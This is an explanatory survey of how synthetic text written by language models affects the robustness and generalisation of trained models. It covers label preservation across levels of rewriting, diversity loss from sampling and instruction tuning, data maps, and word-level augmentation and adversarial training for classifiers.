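# How LLM-generated training text affects the robustness and generalisation of language models

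## Robustness, generalisation and the five levels at which text is changed

Synthetic text is text that one language model, the generator, has written or rewritten and that another model, the trained model, then learns from. The trained model may be anything from a small classifier to a large language model. Synthetic text is cheaper than expert-annotated text, which takes time and money to produce, and some fields have little text to annotate. Many engineers also expect synthetic text to make the trained model perform better on unfamiliar inputs, but this is much harder to check than the savings.

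A training set is the set of examples a model learns from. A label is the correct answer for an example, such as "positive" for a favourable film review. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. Fine-tuning is the shorter stage that follows, in which the model learns a particular task from a far smaller set.

Augmentation adds altered or new examples to an existing training set. In *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, Inoshita (2026) describes it as generating rN examples from N human examples and training the classifier on the union of the two sets. With 1,000 human reviews and r = 0.5, the classifier trains on 1,500 reviews. Augmentation is usually expected to help because large neural networks tend to fit the peculiarities of a small training set and then do badly on unseen examples, as Bayer,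 Kaufhold and Reuter (2021) explain at length in *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification*.

### Four abilities under two names

Researchers use "robustness" and "generalisation" loosely. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed 619 experiments and treated robustness as one type of generalisation. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, instead counted performance on a new source of data as a form of robustness. Their general measure is the probability that f(x′) = y′, where f is a model trained on examples from a distribution D and the test examples (x′, y′) come from a different distribution D′, so the result depends on what D′ contains.

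A model resists noise and rewording if it gives the same answer when someone misspells a word or asks the question differently. Researchers measure this by how far accuracy, the share of test examples the model gets right, drops from the clean test set to altered copies. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports these drops over six multiple-choice benchmarks, using the most harmful change in each group. Word-level noise such as typos and split words lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, by 6.5 points, and paraphrases lowered it by 0.4. OpenAI's GPT-5 lost 9.3 and 5.7 points respectively. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, lost 9.4 points to word-level noise and nothing to paraphrase. These figures may understate the effect of paraphrase, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have put the questions into more standard, easier wording.

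Average accuracy can also hide instability. If a new wording makes a model fail on ten questions and succeed on ten others, its accuracy stays the same. Romanou and colleagues therefore scored each answer as 1 or 0 for every question and every variant. They split the variance of these scores into variance between questions, which arises because some are harder, and variance between variants of the same question. For some models, the within-question part was as much as half of the total. This is an upper bound on the effect of wording, because the team ran each variant once and the figure therefore includes ordinary randomness in the output.

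A model resists shortcuts when it does not rely on spurious features, which predict the label in the training data without determining it. If most festival reviews in a training set happen to be favourable, for example, a classifier can score well by treating the word "festival" as praise. Hupkes and colleagues describe a real case in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models guessed the label from the second sentence alone, helped by negation words that often went with contradictions. Researchers measure resistance with a challenge set in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. They can also report worst-group accuracy, the score on the group of examples the model handles worst, which in the festival example would probably be hostile festival reviews.

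A classifier trained on film reviews must transfer to another source of data if it is used to sort reviews of kitchen equipment. In-distribution test data come from the same source as the human training data, and out-of-distribution data come from a different one, so the natural measure of transfer is the out-of-distribution score, read alongside the in-distribution score. Transfer needs its own test because robustness to artificial changes may not improve it. Wang and colleagues cite work on image classifiers in which such robustness brought little or no gain under natural changes of source.

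The last ability, using a learned fact in a new form, matters mostly for language models. A model that learns "B's mother is A" in fine-tuning may fail to answer "Who is A's son?" *The Reversal Curse* (2023) established this failure, which persisted when the researchers enlarged the training set to 40,000 documents. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested for the same failure with invented words, so that pre-training could not supply the answer. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". Other tests asked for a rephrasing of a trained fact or a conclusion from two facts together. The researchers measured the share of correct choices.

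Accuracy suits tests with balanced labels but misleads when one label dominates. If 90 of 100 test reviews are positive, a classifier that always answers "positive" has an accuracy of 0.90. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all labels. For each label, precision P is the share of the model's predictions of that label that are correct, recall R is the share of true cases that the model finds, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). In this example, F1 is about 0.95 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", so macro F1 is only 0.47. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, warns that a second formula, also called macro F1, averages precision and recall over the labels before taking the harmonic mean, and that the two results can differ by as much as 0.5.

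### One review at five levels

Granularity is the size of the unit that the generator changes. Surveys cut the scale in different places: *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (2023) has character, token, phrase and document levels, while *From Big to Small Without Losing It All* (2023) has character, word, sentence and document. Five levels suit text from language models, with single characters counted under the token and a separate level for the passage, because question-answering data pair a question with a paragraph. Take an invented review with the label "positive":

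"I saw this at a festival. The plot is thin, but the two leads are superb and kept me watching to the end."

| Level | What the generator does | Should the label survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Changes "superb" to "excellent" | Yes |
| Span | Changes "at a festival" to "on a long flight" | Yes |
| Span | Changes "superb and kept me watching to the end" to "worse and I left before the end" | No, the review is now negative |
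| Sentence | Rewrites the second sentence as "There is little story here, yet both main actors are outstanding and I never looked away" | Yes |
| Passage | Rewrites the whole review as one paragraph and adds a question with its answer | Yes for the sentiment; the answer needs a separate check |
| Document | Expands the review into an article with a plot summary and background on the director | Yes for the overall verdict; labels on single sentences may fail |

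Bayer and colleagues use the word "safety" for the probability that a label survives a given kind of change. Light character noise is mostly safe, and word swaps are less so. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people film and service reviews in which attack programs had replaced a few words to fool a classifier. The participants gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered reviews, compared with 88.78% of untouched ones, so the swaps account for a loss of about 17 points. Ordinary synonym replacement probably does less harm, because it isn't designed to fool a classifier. In two of the nine programs, BAE and CLARE, a model trained to fill in blanks proposed the new words. Such a model can complete "the two leads are ___" with "dull" as easily as "superb", and people recovered the original label only 55.4% of the time, which is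 close to chance.

Changing a text's meaning can leave its label correct. For example, a film review can be edited to say that the reviewer saw the film on a flight instead of at a festival, without changing the verdict. Romanou and colleagues checked only whether the correct answer stayed correct and the necessary information remained, and 99.8% of the cases they judged passed. For *perturber*, a catalogue of 68 text changes, Tran (2026) had a language model judge whether both versions meant the same thing, and 74% of word-level changes passed. The two collections also differ, so Tran's stricter criterion may explain only part of the gap.

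At the span level, a counterfactual edit makes a small change that deliberately reverses the correct label. The edit is an error only if the text keeps its old label. A good model should change its answer after a counterfactual edit but not after a typo.

When paraphrasing a sentence fails, it tends to be because the rewrite is weaker than the original. For example, "The plot is thin and the leads are fine" is fluent but gives no clear verdict. In *An Exploratory Evaluation of LLM-Assisted Rewriting of Moderate-Complexity Financial Sentences* (2026), GPT and Qwen models rewrote financial sentences under three prompts. Rewrites from one prompt scored above 90 on an automatic measure of shared meaning, while those from the other two scored in the 60s. Neutral sentences kept their sentiment less reliably than positive or negative ones. Between 38% and 72% of the rewrites passed a filter for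 meaning, sentiment and successful grammatical parsing, depending on the model and the prompt.

At the passage level, the label is often a string of words from the passage. Suppose the question is "Who kept the reviewer watching?" and the stored answer is "the two leads". Rewriting the passage to say "both main actors" keeps the fact but breaks the example, because the stored answer no longer appears in the passage. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) addressed this problem when rewording SQuAD, a standard question-answering set, by instructing the generator to leave the answer string unchanged.

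Labels on whole documents can depend on structure, such as a mark on each sentence that belongs in the summary. Shang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Preserving Document-Level Data Augmentation via Discourse Parsing*, had the generator change the topic but keep the number and order of sentences, so that each mark could be transferred to the new sentence in the same position. They compared this with having a language model label the new documents from scratch. On an Indonesian summarisation set, training on original and synthetic documents together gave a BLEU score (overlap with a reference text, from 0 to 1) of 0.779 with transferred labels and 0.572 with regenerated ones. On an English news set the gap was small, 0.775 against 0.748. The labelling model had only seven billion parameters, and a stronger one might narrow the difference.

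### Rewriting an example and writing a new one

Every row of the table starts from an existing review, but a generator can also write one from only an instruction, such as "write a positive film review". Inoshita distinguishes the two methods by whether the input includes an existing training example, called an anchor. When a method rewrites an anchor, the old label may no longer fit the new text, while text generated without an anchor may not match the label it was written for.

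Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, excludes unanchored generation from data optimisation because it does not improve existing data, but counts it as augmentation when its output enlarges an existing set. Without an anchor, everything in the example except the label comes from the generator. This allows more variety in principle, but it also exposes the data to the generator's weaknesses, which *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (2026) notes are worst in languages with little text to learn from.

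### Two ways for synthetic data to differ from human data

Let p(x, y) be the probability of input x with label y in human data, and let q(x, y) be the same probability in synthetic data. They factor as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) and q(x, y) = q(x) q(y | x), and the two distributions can differ in either factor.

If q(x) differs from p(x) but the label given the input stays the same, the result is covariate shift. For example, synthetic reviews might be longer or tidier than human ones but still correctly labelled. If q(y | x) differs from p(y | x), the same text has a different label. Hupkes and colleagues give the example "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. In synthetic data, the more common cause is label noise, which occurs when a rewrite changes a review's verdict but the old label is kept. Covariate shift may even help if it covers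 inputs that the human set lacks, whereas wrong labels teach the model a wrong rule.

A rewriter turns a text x into x′ with probability g(x′ | x) and copies the label, so q(x′, y) = Σₓ p(x, y) g(x′ | x). The copied label is right only if a human reader would give x′ the same label as x. A generator that works without a source text draws a label from a chosen q(y) and then writes a text to match, so q(x, y) = q(y) g(x | y). Here q(y) can also differ from p(y), even when every text fits its label. This happens, for example, if 80% of human reviews are positive and an engineer asks for equal numbers of positive and negative ones.

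Sources define "label shift" differently. Hupkes and colleagues use it for a change in p(y | x), while *Mathematical Challenges in Deep Learning* (2023) uses it for a change in p(y) when p(x | y) stays the same.

In pre-training, the distinction between changing the text and changing the answers mostly disappears, because the next word is the label. Distribution drift is the general name for training data moving away from the human text it is meant to represent. Model collapse may follow when successive models train on one another's output.

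### Variety against error

These pieces suggest that changing a larger unit of text lets the generator add more variety but also gives it more ways to be wrong. This is a hypothesis, and the evidence already complicates both parts of it.

Bayer and colleagues support the case for variety by citing Longpre and colleagues, who found that many augmentation methods bring no gain with large pre-trained models. Such models already ignore most small alterations, so only new linguistic patterns should help them. *Diversity-oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models* (2025) follows this reasoning and trains a paraphraser to vary its output, but reports that checking the correctness of the new text remains difficult.

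Inoshita's results go against this. Across seven classification data sets, the number of distinct wordings barely correlated with macro F1. No method based on a language model did significantly better than repeating real examples from the training set, and on the most imbalanced set, with 28 emotions, the best repetition method led by about 0.06. However, the generators had eight billion parameters, and the test examples came from the same data sets as the training examples. The benchmark therefore measures in-distribution performance with rare labels and does not test the effects of noise, shortcuts or transfer.

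The risk of error does not rise steadily with the size of the change either. The attack programs showed that changing a single word can reverse a review, while Shang and colleagues changed the topic of entire documents and kept the labels good enough that training on the synthetic set alone gave 69.8% exact answers on SQuAD, against 70.8% for the human originals. The constraints on the generator may matter as much as the size of the change. To separate these two effects, researchers have to measure variety, label errors and the trained model's performance separately, and specify which of the four abilities that performance represents.

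## How text written by a language model differs from human text

Language models produce less varied text than human writers do, which limits the variety that their text can add to training data. The gap begins in pre-training, and engineers widen it, usually for good reasons, when they set the rules for how the model picks each word and when they train it to follow instructions.

### Why sampling drops rare wording

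Pre-training maximises the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each next token (a word or part of a word) in human text, so rare wording has little effect on the result. If a phrase accounts for one token in 10,000, halving the probability the model gives it adds less than 0.0001 to the average loss per token. The model also has few examples of the phrase to learn from.

A language model gives some probability to every token in its vocabulary, including absurd ones, because the softmax function that computes the probabilities never outputs zero. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) links this property to the "unreliable tail" of the distribution. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) studied that tail in OpenAI's GPT-2 Large. Together, tens of thousands of unlikely tokens received too much probability,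 and when the model sampled from the full distribution, a news story about stranded whales soon turned to a "white-bat and umidauda migration" across Australia.

Engineers therefore suppress the tail, usually in two ways at once. A temperature t replaces each probability pᵢ with pᵢ^(1/t) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/t), which favours likely tokens when t is below 1. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, sets the rest to zero and rescales what remains. Suppose a generator has to complete "the two leads are ___", and its probabilities happen to match the habits of human reviewers exactly:

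| Next word | Original probability | After temperature 0.7 | After top-p 0.9 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| excellent | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| fine | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| wooden | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |
| miscast | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 |

Human reviewers would write "wooden" or "miscast" 8 times in 100, but after truncation the generator never does. This loss compounds with length. If truncation removed 5% of human choices at each step, only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of human sentences of 20 tokens would still be possible. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that sampling methods with a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a non-zero true probability. This guarantee does not stop these methods from excluding rare words that humans would use.

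Cutting off the least likely tokens need not make text much more predictable overall. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. It equals 1 when the model gave every token a probability of 1, and it rises as the text becomes less predictable. Holtzman and colleagues brought the perplexity of sampled text close to that of human text by tuning p. But their model, GPT-2, had only been pre-trained, whereas most models used since then to generate synthetic text have also been trained to follow instructions.

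### Measuring variety and distance

Researchers have many ways to measure variety within a corpus and distance between two corpora. Several use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes for texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

| Measure | Calculation | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | Different runs of n tokens ÷ all runs of n tokens | Variety of wording |
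| Self-BLEU | Average overlap in wording within a set of texts | Repetition, so a high score means little variety |
| Heaps' law | Fit V(n) = K·n^β, where V(n) is the number of different words in n tokens | How fast new words keep appearing |
| Mean embedding distance | Average over pairs of 1 − cos(angle between embeddings) | Variety of meaning |
| Vendi score | exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix divided by the number of texts | Effective number of different texts |
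| KL divergence | Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)) | Distance between two distributions |
| Affinity | 1 ÷ average shift of each label's mean embedding after augmentation | Closeness to the original set |
| Wasserstein distance | Least average movement that turns one set of points into the other | Distance between two sets |

A corpus can become more varied by one measure but not by another. In *Diversity-oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models*, simulated typing errors raised the average vocabulary of 12 training sets from 4,737 to 5,939 tokens, more than any other method did, while the average distance between embeddings stayed at about 8.94.

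Instruction tuning produces a similar split between wording and content. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open Olmo 3 models from the base model through every later training stage, drawing 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks. The mean embedding distance between answers fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 and 0.11 for two finished assistants, and the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Wording did not narrow in the same way. On story prompts, one assistant's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the stories differed more in wording than in content.

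The training data seem to affect a model's variety more than the training method does. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.3 million worked examples written by two other language models, and at that stage it lost 62% of the base model's variety. The ordinary assistant learned from a broader mix of sources and was 38% below the base model at the same stage, although its training had started from the less varied reasoning model. A version that learned only from rewards, without example answers, kept 93%. Synthetic training text therefore probably explains part of the reduced variety of today's generators, though the two data sets also differed in other ways.

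Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the drop in variety remained on MBPP, a set of programming problems, and 83.4% remained on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format.

*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) compares the human answers in Dolly, a set of about 15,000 questions, with answers to the same questions from 12 models, sampled at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9. The synthetic answers averaged 243.2 tokens and the human ones 78.5. On a scale where 100 means no repeated wording, human answers scored 89.15 and the models between 75.77 and 86.45. Length may account for some of that gap, since longer texts have more room for repetition. Models with more than 400 billion parameters were no more varied in wording than those with about 10 billion. Human answers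 were only slightly more varied in meaning, with a mean embedding distance of 0.971 compared with 0.951 for synthetic answers.

The gap in vocabulary between human and synthetic text grows with the size of the corpus. The fitted Heaps' law had K = 12.51 and β = 0.6178 for human answers, and K = 21.00 and β = 0.5565 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. At 10,000 tokens, these fits give about 3,700 different words for human text and 3,500 for GPT-4o. At a million tokens, they give about 64,000 and 46,000. A small sample of synthetic text can therefore seem to have as rich a vocabulary as human text even when the full training set does not.

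Schaffelder and Gatt also measured how well Llama 3.1 8B predicted the answers. Its median perplexity was 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on those of other small models and 7.04 on human ones. A model learns little from training on text it already predicts almost perfectly.

### Whether more variety helps in fine-tuning

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, directly controlled the variety of the generated data. For short stories, they gave the generator more or fewer seed topics. For questions about long texts, they replaced some of the new questions with rewordings of others. They fine-tuned models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters on seven levels of variety for each task, then measured the loss on human test data.

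Loss on human text mostly fell as the synthetic training sets became more varied, but every synthetic set gave a higher loss than the human one. The most varied story sets had a higher share of distinct five-token sequences than the human stories, but this extra variety was largely unlike what people write. Their KL divergence from the human set was between 2.45 and 3.02, compared with at most 0.011 for the question sets. In a repeat of the question-answering test with training sets of different sizes, more variety made the smallest model worse. Training on text that resembles human writing lowers loss on human text, so these results measure in-distribution fit, not robustness to noise or reliance on shortcuts.

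Using several generators is another way to add variety. Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned Llama models on the Dolly questions with answers from one model, from four models or from people, and measured perplexity on held-out human answers, where lower is better. Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.33 before fine-tuning, 11.04 after training on its own answers, 6.88 with answers from four small models and 4.34 with human answers. The same four scores for the 70-billion-parameter version, with generators of about its own size, were 5.94, 5.86, 4.42 and 3.68.

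This comparison, however, changes both the number of sources and the model families they come from. All the single-source answers came from Llama models, while the mixed sets included three other model families. The benefit may come from text unlike the trained model's own, rather than from variety itself.

### Data maps

Corpus statistics do not show which examples a model learns from. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, introduced data maps for this purpose. They trained a classifier for E epochs (full passes through the training set) and recorded, after each epoch e, the probability pₑ(y | x) that it gave to the correct label y of example x. Two numbers place the example on the map:

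- Confidence: μ = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ(y | x)
- Variability: σ = √[(1/E) Σₑ (pₑ(y | x) − μ)²]

A third number, correctness, is the share of epochs in which the classifier chose the right label. Suppose the classifier gives the right label for a review probabilities of 0.92, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97 over four epochs. The review's confidence is 0.95 and its variability 0.02, so it is easy to learn. A review with probabilities of 0.20, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.80 has a confidence of 0.55 and a variability of 0.30, which makes it ambiguous. A review whose probability stays near 0.05 is hard to learn.

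Ambiguous examples helped transfer the most. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the most variable, or ambiguous, third of WinoGrande, a test of which noun fits a gap in a sentence. Compared with training on all the data, accuracy rose from 86.0% to 87.6% on a separately collected test set and fell from 79.7% to 78.7% in-distribution. When they used only the most ambiguous 17%, the model stayed at chance, but it learned again once they replaced a tenth of those examples with easy ones.

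Many hard examples turned out to be labelling errors. A simple detector, trained on examples with deliberately flipped labels, flagged likely errors in the original data. When a sample was re-annotated by hand, 67% of the flagged WinoGrande examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the rest.

### Replacing human text altogether

In September 2026, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, used data maps to compare human and synthetic training sets. They chose four tasks:

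- SST-5, a set of film reviews in five grades from very negative to very positive
- a set of Twitter posts with one or more emotions each
- part-of-speech tagging on English web text
- dependency parsing on the same web text, where the model must find the word on which each word grammatically depends

Six open language models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, generated the synthetic datasets. The team trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that engineers still use as a base for classifiers. For tasks with several labels per text, they averaged the probabilities of the correct labels before computing confidence and variability.

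The models generated texts from four prompts. The plainest gave the task and the average length of the human texts, and another added two human examples. A "difficulty-aware" prompt included two examples each from the easy, ambiguous and hard regions of the map of the human texts, and the last prompt added an instruction to write only ambiguous texts. None of these had a consistent effect on the maps. Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how often values in one set exceed those in another. On film reviews, the request for ambiguous texts raised variability for Gemma 27B (a delta of 0.24 relative to the plain prompt) and lowered it for Gemma 12B (−0.08). Accuracy followed no pattern either. On Yelp reviews, the difficulty-aware prompt gave the highest accuracy of the four for Gemma 27B and the lowest for Llama.

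Repetition was a larger practical problem. The team discarded any text whose Jaccard similarity (shared pieces divided by all pieces) with another synthetic text or a human example exceeded 0.4. To match the size of the human set, they often had to generate 3 to 25 times more texts. In tagging and parsing, they had lowered the sampling settings to get valid labels and correct formatting, which reduced variety further. The comparisons below therefore use strictly filtered synthetic text, which was less repetitive than the raw output.

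Most synthetic sets for sentiment and emotion were easier to learn than the human ones. Gemma 27B's emotion set had no hard region. This is partly helpful, because many hard human examples are mislabelled, but it also removes difficult examples that are correctly labelled. Parsing showed the opposite pattern, with Gemma 27B's set lacking even the easy region.

The next table gives results when synthetic text replaced all the human text. The scores are accuracy for sentiment and tagging, Jaccard similarity for emotions and, for parsing, the share of words with both the right parent word and the right relation. The third column gives results for the difficulty-aware prompt with up to four generators (Llama 8B, Olmo 7B, Qwen 8B and Gemma 12B). The last column gives the best result from any generator and prompt.

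| Task and test set | Human data | Synthetic data | Best synthetic set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, SST-5 | 58.1 | 38.3–43.0 | 44.1 |
| Sentiment, Yelp (out-of-distribution) | 57.1 | 37.6–44.1 | 53.9 |
| Emotions | 59.0 | 26.4–40.8 | 43.5 |
| Tagging, web text | 93.0 | 71.9–82.2 | 83.9 |
| Tagging, other sources (out-of-distribution) | 94.4 | 74.9–86.7 | 88.8 |
| Parsing, web text | 93.2 | 8.5–24.9 | 36.2 |
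| Parsing, other sources (out-of-distribution) | 92.3 | 8.6–27.9 | 39.5 |

These tests replaced human text with synthetic text, so they do not show what happens when an engineer adds synthetic text to a human set. The generators were also far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Tagging accuracy under the difficulty-aware prompt rose with generator size, from 73.1% with Gemma 4B to 80.5% with 12B and 83.9% with 27B, so larger generators would probably close some of the gap.

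Part of the gap on SST-5 may come from the balance of labels rather than the text. The team asked for equal numbers of reviews in each of the five grades. The Yelp test set has the same balance, since classifiers that had learned nothing scored exactly 20.0% on it, but the SST-5 test set does not. The results fit this mismatch, which is the shift in q(y) from the previous section. With the plain prompt, the classifiers from all six generators scored 5 to 11 points higher on Yelp than on SST-5, while the classifier trained on human reviews scored one point lower. On Yelp in Spanish and French, the best synthetic sets did about as well as the human ones (49.3% against 49.7% in Spanish, and 48.4% against 48.0% in French). However, the human reviews in those languages were machine translations, which may have made them worse training data.

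Wrong labels explain more of the gap in parsing. Llama could not produce usable output for tagging or parsing, and Olmo and Gemma 4B failed on parsing. In the remaining sets, Lago and colleagues corrected invalid tags on 1.64% of words on average, but repairs to tree structure reached 28.36%. These repairs make a tree well-formed but not necessarily correct, and they note that agreement with human annotators is hard to verify.

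They also tested whether they could use the maps to pick out a better third of the data, as Swayamdipta and colleagues had done. For human reviews, the third with the highest confidence worked well, giving 56.5% on SST-5 and 57.3% on Yelp. The highest-confidence third of the synthetic sets gave only 17.6–38.6% and 20.0–31.6%. Synthetic data generally did best with the third highest in correctness. For Gemma 12B, that third gave 47.6% on Yelp, compared with 44.1% for the full set.

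The order reversed for two generators when the classifier was trained on the hardest examples, the third with the lowest confidence. Accuracy on Yelp was then 34.4% with human reviews, 35.7% with Llama's and 49.8% with Gemma 12B's, perhaps because the "hard" texts from a generator that writes mostly easy ones resemble ordinary human reviews. With Olmo's and Qwen's reviews, accuracy was 20.0%, which is no better than chance. An engineer who has tuned a selection rule on human examples would have to test it again for each generator.

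## Changing single words and characters

An engineer who keeps the human-written training set can add copies of its examples with a word or a few characters changed. The copies cost almost nothing to make, and each one gives the model another input that should get the same answer. The table shows the common operations applied to one sentence of the invented film review.

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
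| None | The plot is thin, but the two leads are superb |
| Synonym replacement | The plot is slender, but the two leads are superb |
| Random insertion | The plot is thin, but the two story leads are superb |
| Random swap | The superb is thin, but the two leads are plot |
| Random deletion | The plot is thin, the two are superb |
| Inserted punctuation | The plot ; is thin, but the two ? leads are superb |
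| Typographical noise | The plto is thin, but the two laeds are superb |
| Substitute from a language model | The plot is thin, but the two actors are superb |

Only the last operation produces synthetic text in the strict sense, because fixed rules can carry out the others. These rules take little compute and are the baseline that language models have to outperform.

### Random edits

*EDA* (Wei and Zou, 2019), short for "easy data augmentation", combines synonym replacement, insertion, swapping and deletion. For a sentence of l words, the program picks one operation and makes αl changes, since long sentences can absorb more noise. Deletion removes each word with probability α. Wei and Zou tested two older kinds of neural network on five classification tasks. Adding the altered copies to the training data raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 79.9% with 500 training examples and from 87.8%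 to 88.6% with the full sets. An α of about 0.1 worked best, and deleting up to half the words severely reduced accuracy.

Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021), in *AEDA*, inserted only punctuation, from one mark up to a third of the sentence length, and left every word in its original order. They compared this with their own rerun of EDA. With 500 examples, EDA raised average accuracy from 75.0% to 76.8%, and punctuation raised it to 78.2%. With the full sets, EDA lowered accuracy from 87.9% to 86.3%, while punctuation raised it to 88.4%. However, the rerun put EDA at a disadvantage because it added 16 copies of each sentence at every size, whereas Wei and Zou recommend only four for sets of 5,000 or more.

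Both effects are small when the classifier starts from a pre-trained model. When Karimi and colleagues trained a classifier based on BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, adding one punctuated copy of each training sentence raised accuracy from 91.10% to 91.76% on film reviews and from 97.0% to 97.2% on classifying questions by type. The second gain amounts to one more correct answer in a test set of 500. Adding EDA copies instead lowered the two scores by 0.11 and 1.0 points. Wei and Zou had warned that EDA might not help pre-trained models much.

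### The claim that word edits harm large models

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, that EDA often makes large language models worse on most tasks. They attribute this to shifts in token use and damage to long-range dependencies. They cite no experiment at that point, but they name *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) as the evaluation of the methods in that part of the survey.

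Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, a Google model with under a billion parameters, on four tasks, and DeBERTa-large, a model of similar size, on a fifth. For each task they chose three test sets from other sources, favouring those where scores fell most. After training on Amazon product reviews, T5-large scored 90.9% on other Amazon reviews, 75.2% on film reviews and 49.9% on Twitter posts. Yuan and colleagues then tried five standard remedies, including data augmentation. Some helped in particular cases, but none was significantly better than ordinary fine-tuning.

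This result supports a narrower claim than the survey's, that there is no dependable gain in transfer for models much smaller than the ones the survey mainly covers. Yuan and colleagues also tested larger models such as LLaMA and GPT-3.5, but they compared ways of prompting and fine-tuning them, not the five remedies. The lack of a gain is unsurprising, since replacing "thin" with "slender" in a product review does not make it resemble a tweet. Word edits are better suited to teaching models to resist noise.

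### Why the label usually survives

The label copied from the original review usually still fits after a word edit, because most words in a review don't express an opinion and several of the others often express the same one. Even if the opinion depends on a single word, deletion with α = 0.1 removes that word only one time in ten, and removing it more often makes the opinion unclear than reverses it.

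Negation is the main exception. If the program deletes "not" from "This is not a good film", a negative review becomes positive but keeps its negative label. Swapping two words can also reverse the meaning, for example by turning "slow but never dull" into "dull but never slow". EDA's synonym replacement and insertion skip stop words, the common function words that on many lists include "not", but its swaps and deletions can affect any word.

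Wei and Zou checked whether altered sentences kept their labels by comparing how a trained network represented them and the originals. The representations were similar. This check is partly circular, since a network that is insensitive to a missing "not" would also represent the two sentences similarly, so human judgement is a better test.

### Searching for the word that flips a prediction

Random edits mostly touch words that the classifier already handles well. Adversarial training instead looks for the changes that it handles badly, in a loop:

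1. Find the word change that most lowers the probability of the correct label, ideally one that flips the prediction.
2. Add the altered example to the training data with its original label.
3. Retrain the classifier and search again, because its weak points have moved.

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, applied this loop to single words and defined a measure for the result. Take the sentences that a classifier labels correctly. A word w flips a sentence if putting w in place of one of its words, at any position, changes the prediction. Let κ(w) be the share of sentences that w flips, and let V be the classifier's vocabulary. Then

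ρ = 1 − (1/|V|) Σ κ(w), summed over all words w in V.

1,000 sentences and 30,000 words make 30 million pairs of sentence and word, and a ρ of 90% means that 3 million of those pairs allow a flip. Xu and colleagues computed ρ exhaustively for BERT and got 90.9% for news topics and 83.8% for film reviews, which took 197 and 115 hours on one graphics processor. 95% of the words in the vocabulary could each flip at least 6.5% of the news items and 12.4% of the reviews. For their other experiments they used a faster search that stops after a run of failures. It can miss flips, so the ρ values below are upper bounds.

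Their attack tries the 50 words with the highest κ at every position in a sentence. Among the versions that flip the prediction, it picks the one with the highest combined score for fluency and similarity in meaning to the original. It succeeded on at least 73% of correctly classified test sentences in all eight combinations of four data sets and two classifiers, BERT and the smaller DistilBERT. Human annotators judged that the original label still applied to 87% of the altered news items and 93% of the altered film reviews. Some of the apparent errors may therefore have been correct, because the alteration had changed the right label.

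The defence makes its examples by replacing words according to the classifier's own gradients, not with a generator, although the paper's subtitle refers to synthetic examples from language models. For each position i and candidate word w, the program computes ⟨∇ log f(y | x), e(w) − e(xᵢ)⟩, where f(y | x) is the probability of the correct label, e is a word's embedding and the gradient is taken with respect to e(xᵢ). This estimates how much the log-probability of the correct label would change if w replaced xᵢ, and the program makes the replacement with the largest estimated decrease. These examples filled half of each training batch. The other half mixed original sentences, sentences with random replacements and sentences into which the program had put a word typical of another label.

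The next table compares this defence with random word replacement alone. Each figure is the change in percentage points from the undefended classifier, averaged over the four data sets.

| Measure | BERT, random | BERT, defence | DistilBERT, random | DistilBERT, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ on training sentences | +9.4 | +14.6 | +7.9 | +13.9 |
| ρ on test sentences | +5.4 | +8.7 | +4.9 | +8.4 |
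| Success rate of the attack | −8.2 | −30.4 | −0.6 | −21.2 |

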